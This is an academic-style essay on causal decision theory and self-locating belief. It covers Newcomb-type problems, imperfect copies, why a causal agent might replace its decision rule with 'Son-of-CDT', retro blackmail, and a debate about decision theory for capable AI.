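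### Generalised generalised thirding

Cooper and colleagues' most general method drops the simulations and works directly with the rate of change. They call it *generalised generalised thirding*. For each dependant it uses a weight ρ and a function τ that translates the agent's acts into the dependant's:

F(π + ε(π′ − π)) ≈ F(π) + ερ · (τ(π′) − F(π))

When the agent's policy moves a small step from π towards π′, the dependant's policy moves towards τ(π′) at ρ times the rate, where ρ is the dependant's weight. The agent's credence that it is at a location is then proportional to the expected number of visits to that location multiplied by the weight of the dependant that acts there. An exact copy can have a weight of 1, which gives ordinary generalised thirding.

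In the second version of the robbery, Dorothea can give herself a weight of 0.8 and Theodora a weight of 2. Theodora decides twice, so Dorothea's credence in being herself is 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 · 2) = 1/6. If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is Theodora, her cooperation raises the probability that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, which is worth 0.2 · 3 = 0.6. Cooperating therefore gains

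5/6 · 0.6 − 1/6 · 2 = 1/6

When every dependence function is differentiable, CDT with these beliefs can follow a policy if and only if no small shift towards any act would raise the policy's ex ante value. Every ex ante optimal policy meets this condition, so the result extends Taylor's theorem to imperfect copies. It shares that theorem's weakness, because a local optimum, or even a minimum like Dorothea's 0.36, can also meet the condition.

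These credences are hard to interpret as ordinary beliefs. Different choices of weights lead to the same acts. In the second version of the robbery, Cooper and colleagues' local simulation model gives Dorothea a credence of 1/3 in being herself, while the weights above give 1/6, and no evidence could show her which is right.

The method also makes CDT respond to correlations with things other than predictors and copies. The ex ante value counts every correlation between the agent's policy and the world, and the definition of a dependant doesn't exclude the gene in the smoking story. If the agent's policy is evidence about the gene and the model includes the gene as a dependant, CDT with these beliefs can abstain from smoking, as EDT does. The argument about identifying with things that function alike doesn't support this, because a gene doesn't function like the agent.

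### Where no reasonable self-locating beliefs suffice

When a dependence function is discontinuous, changing the agent's self-locating beliefs may not help. Cooper and colleagues prove this with an example in which a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if she foresees that the agent will drink it with any probability above zero. Drinking unpoisoned wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0 and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, so the ex ante optimal policy is never to drink.

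Suppose the agent expects to follow this policy. If it is the prediction, its act makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink in any case. If it is the real agent, the wine is safe and drinking gains 1. So if the agent has any credence in being the real one, drinking looks better, and the policy is not ratifiable.

The theorem rules out every theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. First, wherever an exact copy of the agent may exist, the agent must give some credence to being that copy, and must believe that its act makes the copy more likely to act the same way. Second, the agent must give no credence to situations that its policy makes impossible. Without the second condition, an agent could avoid the poison by worrying that the wine is already poisoned, even though its own policy guarantees that it isn't.

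The problem comes from the jump at zero, because never drinking is optimal only if the predictor can detect any probability of drinking above zero. If the predictor instead ran N simulations and poisoned the wine whenever any of them drank, the best policy would be to drink with a probability of about 1 in 202N, which is above zero however large N is. CDT could follow that policy.

The positive results also require the agent and its dependants to randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes. A predictor has already simulated the agent and put $3 in the box the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if the simulation took neither. An agent that randomises independently of its simulation can pick each box with probability 1/2 and expect to gain ½ · $3 − $1 = $0.50. If the agent and its simulation always make the same random choice, any box the agent buys is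 empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But an agent that expects to take neither box believes that each contains the $3 with probability 1/2, so it prefers to pay for a box if it has any credence in being the real agent.

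## Why a causal agent may want a successor that is not causal

A CDT agent can sometimes arrange to follow the best policy even if it would reject that policy when the time came to act. In the poisoned-wine problem, for example, before the predictor examines it, the agent could make itself unable to drink. Installing a new decision rule is also an act, so a CDT agent judges it by what it would cause. The change would often bring no benefit, but if someone is about to respond to how the agent decides, keeping CDT can leave the agent worse off.

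### The value of a replacement

Let S be a decision rule that the agent could install at time t, when its history is x. CDT gives this act the value

W(S, t) = E[ U | do(rule from t onward = S), OBS = x ]

Keeping the present rule counts as installing CDT. The agent's incentive to change is the difference between the best rule it could install and the one it has:

I(t) = max W(S, t) − W(CDT, t)

The first term is the value of the best policy the agent could adopt, counting only what adopting it would cause from t onward. The incentive is never negative, because the agent can always keep its current rule. The incentive is also the most value the agent would give up to make the change.

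To calculate the second term, the agent must predict its own later acts correctly. A CDT agent that wrongly expected to one-box would see no reason to change. The second term also includes the value of any later chance to change. If the agent could make the same change tomorrow with the same effect, it would gain nothing by changing today. The calculations below therefore concern the last moment when the change would still work.

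### Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose a perfect predictor will examine the agent tonight and then fill the boxes. If the agent keeps CDT, it will take both boxes tomorrow. The predictor will foresee this, so the agent will get $1,000. If the agent installs a rule that one-boxes, the agent will get $1,000,000, so it has a $999,000 incentive to switch.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If she is right with probability r, a one-boxing successor expects 1,000,000r dollars and a CDT agent expects 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000, so the incentive is

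I = 1,000,000(2r − 1) − 1,000

At 99% accuracy this comes to $979,000, and it falls to zero at 50.05%.

Once the predictor has filled the boxes, a new rule can't affect the probability q that the million is there. Becoming a one-boxer would cost the agent $1,000 and gain it nothing, so it keeps CDT.

The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy works the same way. Before the copying, a CDT agent expects to get 1 if it keeps CDT, because both programs will defect, and 2 if it turns itself into a cooperator, because the copy will cooperate too. After the copying, the agent can change only its own program. It treats the probability that the other program cooperates as fixed, so it keeps CDT and defects.

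| Moment of choice | Keep CDT | Switch to one-boxing or cooperating | Incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before a perfect predictor examines the agent | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $999,000 |
| After she has filled the boxes | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 | $1,000,000 × q | 0 |
| Before the copying | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After the copying | 2p + 1 | 2p | 0 |

The agent's incentive of 1 to change its rule before it is copied depends on neither program being able to tell whether it is the original. If they could tell, and the agent cared only about the original's payoff, it would install a rule under which the copy cooperates and the original defects, which would give the original a payoff of 3.

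### The same agent at two times

Soares and Fallenstein combine both Prisoner's Dilemma cases in one story. At t = 1 the agent may modify itself. At t = 2 somebody copies it. At t = 3 each of the two agents may modify itself, and at t = 4 they play the game.

A CDT agent makes itself a cooperator at t = 1. Suppose it misses that chance, perhaps because it learns of the game too late. At t = 3 both agents could still become cooperators, and both would be better off if they did. But each treats the other's decision as fixed, so it expects that it would get one unit less by cooperating. Neither changes, and each gets 1.

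To keep its gain, the agent at t = 1 must also replace the rule its successor will use to decide on further modifications. If the successor cooperates in games but still uses CDT to decide whether to modify itself, then at t = 3 it will expect its copy to cooperate and see that it could get 3 instead of 2 by becoming a defector. The copy reasons identically, so both become defectors and get 1. Soares and Fallenstein accept that an outside programmer who can alter one of the agents after the copying, and wants that agent to do well, should make it defect.

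The agent has the same preferences at t = 1 and t = 3, and both times it picks the option with the highest expected utility. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that preferences and expected utility alone don't determine which option is best. The agent also needs a method for predicting what would happen under each option, and they call the preferences and method together its *optimization target*. A CDT agent's method is to consider an intervention at the moment of choice. An intervention at t = 1 can affect the copy's behaviour but one at t = 3 can't, so the agent ranks the same behaviour differently at the two times.

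Soares and Fallenstein describe this as the target drifting, and CDT recommends preventing the drift. At t = 1 the agent resembles Meacham's agent, who expects to care only about money one day. Each foresees that its later self will choose by a standard it doesn't share now. But the CDT agent's later self will still want exactly what the agent wants at t = 1.

A causal decision theorist could reply that the theory has not changed. An agent following CDT always compares what its present options would cause, and at t = 3 it cannot affect its copy. That description is also fair, and it predicts the same behaviour: at t = 1, the agent would give up anything less than one unit to stop its later self from deciding by CDT.

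Soares and Fallenstein use the story to answer an objection to their research, that an intelligent system could presumably find and repair the faults in its decision rule without help from its programmers. A system that starts with CDT will repair this fault if it gets the chance at t = 1, but if its first chance comes at t = 3, it won't see anything to repair.

### What the incentive depends on

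In Newcomblike problems, a CDT agent has an incentive to change its decision rule only if someone or something will respond to the new rule. To illustrate this, Yudkowsky and Soares offer a CDT agent two binding commitments. The first is to one-box, and it takes effect before the prediction. The second is to give up smoking, in a story where a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and it takes effect before the cancer spreads. The agent accepts the first because the predictor will find out about it and fill the box. It refuses the second because the lesion will do the same damage either way, and the agent would lose the $1,000 that smoking is worth to it. An agent that expects nothing to respond to its rule never has an incentive to change it in these problems, which is why Cohen could conclude that CDT is stable for such an agent.

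The agent must also change its decision rule before others respond to it. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes the philosopher James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, in which a psychologist offers you $1,000 on Monday. On the previous Friday he predicted whether you would accept, and he paid $1,000,000 into your bank account if he thought you would refuse. If he is always right, a CDT agent would gain $999,000 by turning itself into a refuser on Thursday. The same change on Saturday would cost it $1,000, so it would keep its rule.

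Even a change on Thursday would not affect the prediction if the psychologist scanned the agent's brain on Wednesday and used only that scan on Friday. As the philosopher Simon Burgess points out in *The Newcomb problem* (2004), you can influence the prediction only before the predictor has gained the information he uses. Some agents never have that chance. Meacham considers a predictor who makes her prediction before the agent is born. Nothing the agent changes in its lifetime would affect what is in the box, so a CDT agent never has an incentive to change its rule.

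Thirdly, the change has to be detectable. In Parfit's hitchhiker, let r be the driver's accuracy in judging whether the passenger will pay. Becoming an agent that pays then gains it

1,000,000(2r − 1) − 1,000r

dollars compared with staying as it is. At 99% accuracy, the gain is $979,010. If the driver can only guess, so that r is 50%, she is as likely to take a passenger who won't pay as one who will. Becoming a payer then costs $500 on average, since the agent would pay $1,000 half the time for nothing, so a CDT agent doesn't change.

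The agent's incentive also depends on what the driver detects. If she only listens for a sincere tone of voice, the agent's best plan is to practise sounding sincere and then not pay. That way it gets the lift, keeps its money and has no reason to give up CDT. The agent has a reason to become a payer only if the driver can distinguish real payers from good imitations at least some of the time.

Finally, the change must cost less than the agent expects to gain from it. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a perfect predictor will ever examine it and offer it Newcomb's boxes. A change that makes it one-box there and affects nothing else is then worth $999 to it, so it would pay $500 for the change but not $5,000. The successor's behaviour in other problems may also add to the cost. If the successor one-boxes in every case and would meet fifty sets of boxes whose contents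 were settled before the change, the CDT agent would count a loss of $50,000. It would prefer a successor that one-boxes only when the contents are settled after the change.

### Gains with nobody responding

A CDT agent can also want to bind its later choices when nobody will respond to the change, as in Satan's Apple. Eve gets just under 1 unit if she accepts a large finite number of pieces, but −9 if she accepts them all, as a CDT agent does. Her incentive to bind herself before the first offer is therefore just under 10 units. No successor is best, because stopping one piece later is always slightly better, so the maximum in the formula has to be read as a limit.

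Dai's version of the absent-minded driver is another example. A driver who expects always to exit gets 1, but he would get 2 if he never exited. He would therefore gain 1 by locking the steering wheel before setting out so that he can't exit.

Meacham discusses a third case, which he attributes to Reed Richter and which extends Death in Damascus. The man whom Death is waiting for starts in the desert, an hour's walk from both Damascus and Aleppo. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will then eat anyone still outside a city. He sets off towards Aleppo, but after some steps he takes his progress as evidence that Death is waiting there, so he turns round. The same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He spends four extra hours in the desert and then goes to whichever city is nearer. If he had bound himself to one city at the start, he would have spent those hours in a tavern, although Death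 would probably have found him there.

In each of these cases, binding helps the agent coordinate its own later choices. Each case also breaks an assumption behind the proof that step-by-step CDT finds the best policy. Eve makes infinitely many choices, the driver forgets, and the man in the desert treats his past steps as evidence about where Death is instead of remembering them as interventions. So if an agent makes finitely many decisions, remembers perfectly and updates its beliefs as the proof requires, it can gain from changing its rule only through something that responds to the rule.

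### Cheaper and faster successors

An agent may build something that doesn't use CDT for reasons unrelated to any fault in CDT. Soares and Fallenstein mention an environment where an agent can overheat and some choices take more computation than others. An agent in danger of overheating might replace its calculations with a short list of fixed responses, accepting slightly worse choices to stay cool. A chess program similarly saves computation by looking up its opening moves.

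We can separate these gains from the incentive in Newcomb's problem by imagining that computation requires no time or resources and that the successor has the same information as the agent. The overheating agent then has no reason to change. The agent that expects a predictor tonight would still gain $999,000 by becoming a one-boxer, because otherwise it will correctly calculate tomorrow that two-boxing is better, and more computing power would not change that conclusion.

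The two kinds of gain can occur together. A lookup table that one-boxes takes less computation to run than CDT and also gets the million. But a lookup table that copies every act CDT would choose saves only computation, because it two-boxes and the predictor would leave the box empty.

### Rewriting, building and promising

Instead of changing its own code, the agent could build a robot that one-boxes and send it to collect the money, or sign an enforceable promise to take only the opaque box. Suppose all three options would convince the predictor, cost nothing and leave the agent with only the contents of the opaque box. CDT then values each at $1,000,000, because the value of an act depends only on how probable the act makes each outcome, not on whether the same agent later stands in front of the boxes.

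A causal agent values building a robot and rewriting its own code differently when the two actions have different effects. If the agent builds a robot, the agent still exists and still uses CDT. If the predictor examines only the robot but the agent can reach the boxes first, the agent will build a one-boxing robot as a decoy and take both boxes itself. It can't do this after rewriting its own code to one-box, because no agent using CDT remains.

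A promise may work by changing the payoffs without changing the decision rule. In Everitt and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can sign a contract that fines it for two-boxing, and an agent that signs and then takes one box is still following CDT. So a CDT agent that wants to control its future acts doesn't always want to stop following CDT. But the contract costs $300,000, and the agent would rather rewrite itself if it could do so for free.

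Meacham distinguishes two senses in which an agent can *bind* itself. In the first, the agent has additional acts available, each of which leads to the same outcome as carrying out some whole plan. Rewriting itself, building a successor and making a promise can all provide such acts. In the second, the agent has enough willpower to carry out whatever it plans. Willpower doesn't help an agent that keeps following CDT. The agent may plan on Thursday to refuse the psychologist's $1,000, but if it still follows CDT on Monday, it will accept. Sticking to the plan would therefore mean changing its decision rule.

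### How the claim developed

Soares and Fallenstein call CDT "not self-recommending" and credit the term to Skyrms and Meacham. Their sources make several different claims, most of them weaker than the claim that a CDT agent would replace its own rule.

In the 1982 passage that Meacham quotes, Skyrms points out that choosing a decision method for a sequence of problems is itself a decision problem. A rule applied to that problem might recommend itself for some sequences and a conflicting rule for others. Skyrms raises this possibility for decision rules in general and doesn't claim there that CDT fails.

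David Gauthier's 1986 proposal, which Greene quotes, is that a disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other disposition. Gauthier calls this "utility-maximization at the level of dispositions". It is a standard for judging an agent's disposition, but a CDT agent could fail it and still see no gain in changing, for example because the prediction has already been made.

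Two papers from 2004 deal with commitment directly. In *Bayesianism, infinite decisions, and binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne show that the ability to make binding commitments can save perfectly rational agents from sure losses. Satan's Apple comes from that paper. Burgess, in the other paper, comes closest to the calculation in this section, since he advises committing to one-boxing while you can still influence the predictor. But he also holds that two-boxing is rational once that stage is over, and offers the two recommendations together as a solution to Newcomb's problem.

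*Why ain'cha rich?* and Meacham both describe a case from Frank Arntzenius's 2008 paper on causal and evidential decision theory in which evidential agents do worse than CDT agents. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. If an evidential agent hears that it will win, it prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and if it hears that it will lose, it prefers losing $1 to losing $2. It therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and expects to lose $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7. Before the first prediction, the evidential agent would pay up to $14 to bind itself to betting on the Yankees, while the CDT agent has no reason to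 bind itself.

Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* reports that even causal decision theorists agree you should precommit to one-boxing if you can do so before the predictor examines you, because the commitment directly causes the predictor to fill the box. He connects this to his field, which he describes as self-modifying AI.

In a 2010 paper, Meacham explicitly claims that CDT can fail to recommend itself. His example is Satan's Apple, which involves neither a predictor nor a copy. He also finds that the failure disappears if we consider only agents that can bind themselves. Such an agent follows CDT by choosing to bind itself, so its behaviour is then among the best by CDT's own ranking. Evidential decision theory also fails to recommend itself in his example of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An evidential agent takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000,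 although in advance it would rank a rule of always taking one box far higher.

Soares and Fallenstein, like Yudkowsky, are concerned with agents that can modify themselves, and they work out how the claim depends on time. They say in general that an agent about to face a situation where CDT does badly will, by CDT, modify itself to stop using CDT. This is too broad, because an agent about to face boxes that somebody filled last week will also do badly, but CDT tells it not to modify itself. Their own timeline shows the same thing at t = 3.

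Greene's later account helps explain why these claims are easy to confuse. He treats decision theory as a kind of experiment in which we vary either the agent's act or the theory it follows, and see how its wealth changes. Varying the act favours two-boxing by $1,000, while varying the theory favours one-boxing, because the experimenter gives each type of agent a prediction that is accurate for that type. Both experiments measure causal effects. A CDT agent choosing a successor also varies the theory, but only from the present on. On Thursday its comparison agrees with Greene's second experiment, but by Saturday the money is already in the bank or it isn't, so the comparison favours accepting the $1,000.

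## What the successor of a causal agent does

A CDT agent that rewrites itself will choose, from the rules it is able to write, the one with the best effects from that moment on. Soares and Fallenstein write that at time t it would choose the rule of always doing what would have been best according to a causal counterfactual constructed at t. Other writers call this rule *Son-of-CDT*.

### The best policy as seen from one moment

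Let x be the agent's history at time t. Son-of-CDT follows the policy

π* = the policy π that maximises E[ U | do(policy from t onward = π), OBS = x ]

Ordinary CDT makes a new comparison at every decision, using a new intervention and everything it has observed by then. Son-of-CDT keeps using the comparison from t. It is updateless CDT with the agent's beliefs at t in place of its original prior. It therefore needs only a causal model of what would follow if the agent adopted each policy at t, not an account of logical counterfactuals.

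What the successor does depends on what the agent had already learned by t and what its choice could still influence. Counterfactual mugging lets us vary these two factors separately. Omega asks the agent for $100 if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The table shows what a successor built at t does when Omega asks for the money.

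| | Omega predicts from the successor's code | Omega predicted from code it read before t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At t, the agent didn't know how the coin would land | Pays, because the policy of paying was worth $4,950 | Refuses, because paying would cost $50 on average |
| At t, the agent knew that the coin had landed tails | Refuses, because paying would cost $100 | Refuses, because paying would cost $100 |

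A UDT agent whose prior gives heads and tails equal probability pays in all four cases if Omega's prediction depends on the agent's algorithm. Son-of-CDT pays only if, at t, the causal agent was still uncertain about the coin and could still influence the prediction.

### Before and after 7 a.m.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the standard illustration. An agent starts out using CDT and at 7 a.m. gains the ability to rewrite its own code. At 9 a.m. Omega predicts its choice in Newcomb's problem. The successor takes one box if Omega bases the prediction on a scan of the agent at 8 a.m., but takes both if the scan is from 6 a.m.

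Omega is equally well informed in both cases. It can work out from the 6 a.m. scan that the agent will rewrite itself at 7 and what the new program will do, so it correctly predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. The successor gets $1,000, while an agent that one-boxed regardless of the time of the scan would get $1,000,000.

At 7 a.m. the agent doesn't install a rule that always one-boxes, because it evaluates that rule by CDT. The 6 a.m. scan already exists, so the agent treats the contents of the box as fixed and expects to gain $1,000 by making an exception for scans made before 7 a.m. It knows that Omega will foresee the exception, but it doesn't think leaving it out would change Omega's prediction.

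In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the successor likewise cooperates with a clone made after 7 a.m. and defects against one made before. Arbital points out that a clone made at 6 a.m. would also rewrite itself at 7 and end up with the same decision theory. The two would still defect against each other, even though each knows that the other runs the same program.

Clock time is only a rough guide to which correlations the successor takes into account. Suppose that at 8 a.m. Omega scans a backup made at 6 a.m. Nothing the agent did at 7 affected the backup, so the successor takes both boxes. Or suppose a distant civilisation that has had no contact with the agent happens to write the same program at noon. The match between the two programs begins after 7 a.m., but the agent's rewrite didn't cause it, so the successor would defect against the other program. Arbital's *Son of CDT* gives a more exact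 description: the successor acts as if it controls things that are logically correlated with its acts, but only if they are causally downstream of its creation.

The successor often won't know which scan Omega used. Let λ be the probability, judged at 7 a.m., that Omega will use the 8 a.m. scan. If Omega predicts perfectly from either scan, a policy of one-boxing has an expected gain of $1,000,000 × λ from influencing the later scan, and it forgoes $1,000. The successor therefore one-boxes, as UDT would, whenever λ is above 1 in 1,000.

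### Retro blackmail

According to Soares and Fallenstein, Son-of-CDT does well in Newcomblike problems that begin after t but still does badly in those that began earlier. They think the earlier problems matter because anyone with the agent's original source code can create one at will. Their example, *retro blackmail*, is a version of counterfactual blackmail with different timing.

The virus, the $100 million demand and the $150 million of damage to each side are the same, but the researcher now predicts what the agent will do from its original source code. She still releases the virus only if she is confident that the agent will pay. The agent knows the whole situation, and after she obtains the code but before she decides, it can modify itself so that it would refuse. The researcher takes this possibility into account in her prediction.

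The agent's decision about this modification is the one that matters. Call the program that the researcher reasons about the *instance*. It starts from the original code and faces the same decision, but nothing the real agent does now can influence it. The real agent's payoffs, in millions of dollars, are therefore these:

| | The instance accepts the modification | The instance declines it |
| --- | --- | --- |
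| The agent accepts the modification | 0 | −150 |
| The agent declines it | 0 | −100 |

In the left-hand column the researcher expects a refusal and never releases the virus, so the agent's own choice makes no difference. In the right-hand column she releases it, and an agent that can still pay loses $50 million less than one that can't. Declining is never worse and sometimes better, so a CDT agent declines. The instance reasons the same way and also declines. The researcher sees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

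If the agent and the instance had both accepted, the agent would have lost nothing. An agent that accounts for logical dependence compares only the cases where it and the instance do the same thing, so it accepts.

Modifying itself before the researcher obtained anything wouldn't help the CDT agent. The researcher would still base her prediction on the *original* code, which existed before the agent made any choices, so the agent couldn't influence the prediction. Any rule that CDT would install also treats this prediction as something it can't influence. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that CDT and every successor it would choose pay the blackmailer.

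They add that the agent might pay a large sum to *avoid* the modification. Let b be the agent's probability that the instance declines. Accepting the modification then has an expected cost of

150b − 100b = 50b million dollars

If someone else were about to install the modification, a CDT agent would pay up to that amount to stop them. If b is 1, it would pay $49 million, the figure Soares and Fallenstein give. It would then also pay the blackmailer $100 million, losing $149 million in total, and consider itself $1 million better off than if it had allowed the modification.

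### What the agent believes about the instance

The $49 million depends on the agent being certain that the instance will decline. Soares and Fallenstein say only that the agent could consistently believe this, depending on how one draws the causal graph. An agent certain that the instance would accept would be indifferent between accepting and declining. It could then accept, and its belief about the instance would be correct. So CDT doesn't rule out the good outcome, but any doubt that the instance will accept makes declining better.

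The argument also assumes that the agent knows it isn't the instance. Suppose instead that the researcher simulates everything, including the arrival of her demand, so that the simulation argument for one-boxing applies here too. If the agent expects to pay, it gives being simulated and being real a credence of 1/2 each. Refusing in the simulation saves the real agent $100 million, and refusing in reality costs it $50 million. The expected gain from refusing is

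½ · 100 − ½ · 50 = 25 million dollars

The agent therefore refuses without modifying itself. More generally, refusing is better whenever the agent's credence that it is in the simulation is above one third. As in Newcomb's problem, this defence fails if the researcher makes her prediction without running a simulation.

The agent can also be protected if news of the modification reaches the researcher before she acts. Suppose there is a probability λ that she will check the agent's current code first, and that otherwise she will release the virus based on the old code. Accepting the modification costs $150(1 − λ) million in expectation and declining costs $100 million, so a CDT agent accepts if λ is above one third. Retro blackmail therefore needs a victim that can change its code but is unlikely to get news of the change to the blackmailer. A real blackmailer who disliked risk would have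 a reason to look for such news, since she loses $150 million if the agent refuses, but she would also have a reason to make herself hard to reach.

By contrast, the original programmers' choice of program affects every copy that anyone later steals. If they follow CDT and foresee the blackmail, they will therefore write an agent that refuses. This agent is in effect their own successor, with t set at the time of writing. The problem arises when they write a CDT agent and leave it to repair its own decision rule.

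### Whether the successor would change its own rule

Before Omega arrives, a CDT agent might pay an assistant to threaten to shoot the agent unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. Arbital notes that the same agent would later pay $100 to send the assistant away if it unexpectedly had the chance. By then Omega has made its prediction, so the threat only stops the agent from taking an extra $1,000.

Son-of-CDT does not disagree with its later self in this way. If it considers installing a different rule at some time after t, it still judges the change by its value at t. A policy chosen at t could already have prescribed that change, and no policy was worth more at t than π*, so the successor expects no gain from changing. Like the earlier result on CDT's stability, this argument does not cover replacements that need fewer resources to run or have better information.

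Any agents the successor builds inherit the same cutoff date. Arbital says they will all care whether Omega's knowledge of them is causally downstream of the moment when the original CDT agent first wrote code. A descendant built a century later would still take both boxes if Omega predicted its choice from a scan made at 6 a.m. on that first morning.

The successor keeps its weaknesses as well as its strengths. In retro blackmail, it sees no more reason than its parent did to become an agent that refuses to pay, because by its own calculation refusing would cost it another $50 million. An outside observer may think that not becoming such an agent costs it $100 million.

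### One rule or many

In a 2018 exchange with Michael Cohen, Yudkowsky said that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that all CDT agents should tend to build, and that it is as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen replied that Son-of-CDT could be anything, because the best successor depends on facts such as which adversaries are likely to exist.

Both descriptions are partly right, because the instruction "maximise expected utility by the causal counterfactual at t" is the same for every agent, but the policy it selects depends on the agent's beliefs and on t. An agent that expects only blackmailers will prepare for different events than an agent that expects only clones. The same agent would also build different successors at 7 a.m. and 8 a.m. if somebody scanned it in between.

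Arbital describes the algorithm more specifically as logical decision theory (LDT) for correlations formed after 7 a.m. and CDT for those formed before. LDT is a family of theories, including UDT, in which an agent chooses as if it controls the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm appears. Arbital's description of the algorithm holds "in general", but its discussion of unfair problems includes an exception. A being called Upsilon fills the opaque box only for agents that choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and leaves it empty for agents that one-box for any other reason. A CDT agent that expects Upsilon to examine it tomorrow, and expects nothing else of importance, would modify itself to choose alphabetically.

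The cost of writing a program can also produce exceptions. By the 7 a.m. agent's own reckoning, omitting the clause about early scans loses it $1,000 each time it meets a predictor who relied on an early scan. If it expected to meet one such predictor and the clause cost $2,000 to write, it would leave the clause out and one-box every time. So Arbital's description fits an agent that can write any program for free and expects others to respond only to what it would do, not to how it decides.

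### The trouble with naming a theory after its parent

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has two complaints about defining a theory as the "son of" another. The first is that the definition is opaque, because to find out what Son-of-X does, you have to work out what X would turn into and then reason about that new agent, which you probably understand much less well than X. The second is that the definition gives no reason to favour the theory. If you had a good reason to like Son-of-X, you would probably call it something else.

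In simple cases, Son-of-CDT is less opaque than this suggests, since the 7 a.m. rule specifies quite precisely what it does with a scan or a clone. The complaint is stronger when the agent expects many kinds of predictor and adversary, because calculating π* is then impractical and no short description replaces the calculation.

Garrabrant nevertheless found the idea hard to avoid. A UDT agent is supposed to choose its policy without using what it observes later, but some of what it learns is mathematical, such as the millionth digit of π, and it might compute this digit itself while looking for the best policy. Garrabrant's remedy is to choose the policy with a small, fixed amount of computation. The policy then specifies what to do for each possible result of the harder calculations. But an agent with little computing power does the same thing when it writes the program it will run once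 it has more. He concluded that if an agent gains computing power over time, the logically updateless version of its decision rule and the "son of" that rule are the same thing.

Wei Dai noted that it is hard to decide how much computation to allow the agent. An agent with too little may commit to a terrible policy, while one with too much may work out what other agents have committed to and give in to them. If several developers build such agents, each has a reason to make its agent commit sooner than would otherwise be wise.

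One reply to Garrabrant is that a theorist may be dissatisfied with Son-of-X, but this doesn't make it dangerous to build X. On this view, if we trust X's decisions, we should also trust its decision to replace itself with Son-of-X, and if we don't trust them, we are in trouble anyway. Replacing itself is only one of many important things X will do, and we can't check the others in advance either.

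The reply works if our trust covers the particular judgement that X has to make. A critic can trust a CDT agent to design aeroplanes and still think the agent would be wrong to refuse protection from retro blackmail. A causal decision theorist thinks the agent would be right to refuse, and so can trust the successor too. Letting the agent choose doesn't settle their disagreement, because a CDT agent chooses its successor using the same kind of counterfactual that the critic rejects.

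### Dividing ten dollars

Yudkowsky and Cohen argued about whether decision theory would matter for a very capable AI. Cohen thought it more than 99% likely that a superintelligent CDT agent with the right goals would bring about a good future. He understood that it wouldn't remain a CDT agent, but he would also trust any successor it ceded power to. He wanted researchers to spend less time on decision theory and more on problems such as how to give an AI goals that refer to the world outside it.

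Yudkowsky agreed that CDT might be good enough for a first system with a limited task, as long as the system wasn't generally superintelligent, couldn't modify itself freely and considered only things near it in space, time and probability. He expected a CDT system without those limits to lose almost everything to agents that reason by logical dependence.

His example was the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or rejects the division. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose an LDT agent will reject any offer below $9.99. A CDT proposer that knows this offers $9.99, because it keeps a cent that way and would get nothing if it offered less. CDT does no better as the responder, because it accepts any positive offer. In Arbital's version, where the players divide whole dollars and know each other's code, the LDT agent gets $9 in either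 role.

Cohen asked why the CDT agent couldn't replace itself with something unexploitable before any such rival appeared. Yudkowsky answered that the rival will have simulated the CDT agent, predicted what kind of successor it would build, and configured itself to reject low offers from that successor. The CDT agent treats this configuration as a fact it can't influence. A successor that insisted on $5 would get nothing from such a rival, while one that accepted a cent would get the cent, so the CDT agent builds a successor that accepts the cent. Yudkowsky concluded that CDT agents and the agents they build lose every contest of precommitment.

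Cohen then asked how the rival would decide who counts as a successor. The term can't cover every agent created after some CDT agent existed, because at least one human has followed CDT, so it would include everybody. He asked whether rivals would also offer one cent to an LDT system whose human creator had an ancestor who followed CDT. He also pointed out that a CDT agent will consider every kind of agent it could create and, if the rival treats any of them fairly, will build that kind.

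A rival could look only at behaviour and refuse low offers from any agent that would give in, whoever built it. But if the rival's demand depends on what the successor would do, the CDT parent can influence that demand by building a successor that rejects bad deals, and it has good reason to do so. Yudkowsky's exploit requires a rival that sets its demand by reasoning about the parent and then sticks to it, even against a successor that would rather take nothing. Retro blackmail has the same structure, because the researcher relies on the original code and ignores later changes.

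Such stubbornness has a price. A rival that demands $9.99 from an agent that won't pay it loses the $5 it could have had from an even split. Two LDT agents that tried this on each other would both get nothing. Arbital suggests a gentler policy for them, which it presents as informal and unproven. An agent that regards $5 as fair accepts a lower offer q with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

An offer of $4 has about an 83% chance of being accepted, so the proposer expects slightly less than the $5 it would keep by offering an even split. The policy removes the incentive to make low offers without rejecting all of them. A CDT agent could install it in a successor too, if it expected future proposers to read the successor's code.

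Linda Linsefors objected that the rival in Yudkowsky's argument has to know the successor's history. A CDT agent that foresees the problem can hide that history by making the successor look as if it had always followed LDT, or by leaving rivals uncertain about where it came from.

Uncertainty about which agents would give in could be enough to deter a rival from making an extreme demand. Suppose the rival meets agents it can't tell apart. A fraction f would give in to a demand for $9.99, and the others would accept nothing worse than an even split. Demanding $9.99 from everybody earns the rival an average of 9.99f dollars per encounter, and accepting even splits earns $5, so the demand pays only if f is above about 50.05%. A powerful enough rival might try to reconstruct the history by working out the laws of physics and simulating the past. But chance events would make many pasts compatible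 with what it sees, and it couldn't tell from the simulation which one had happened.

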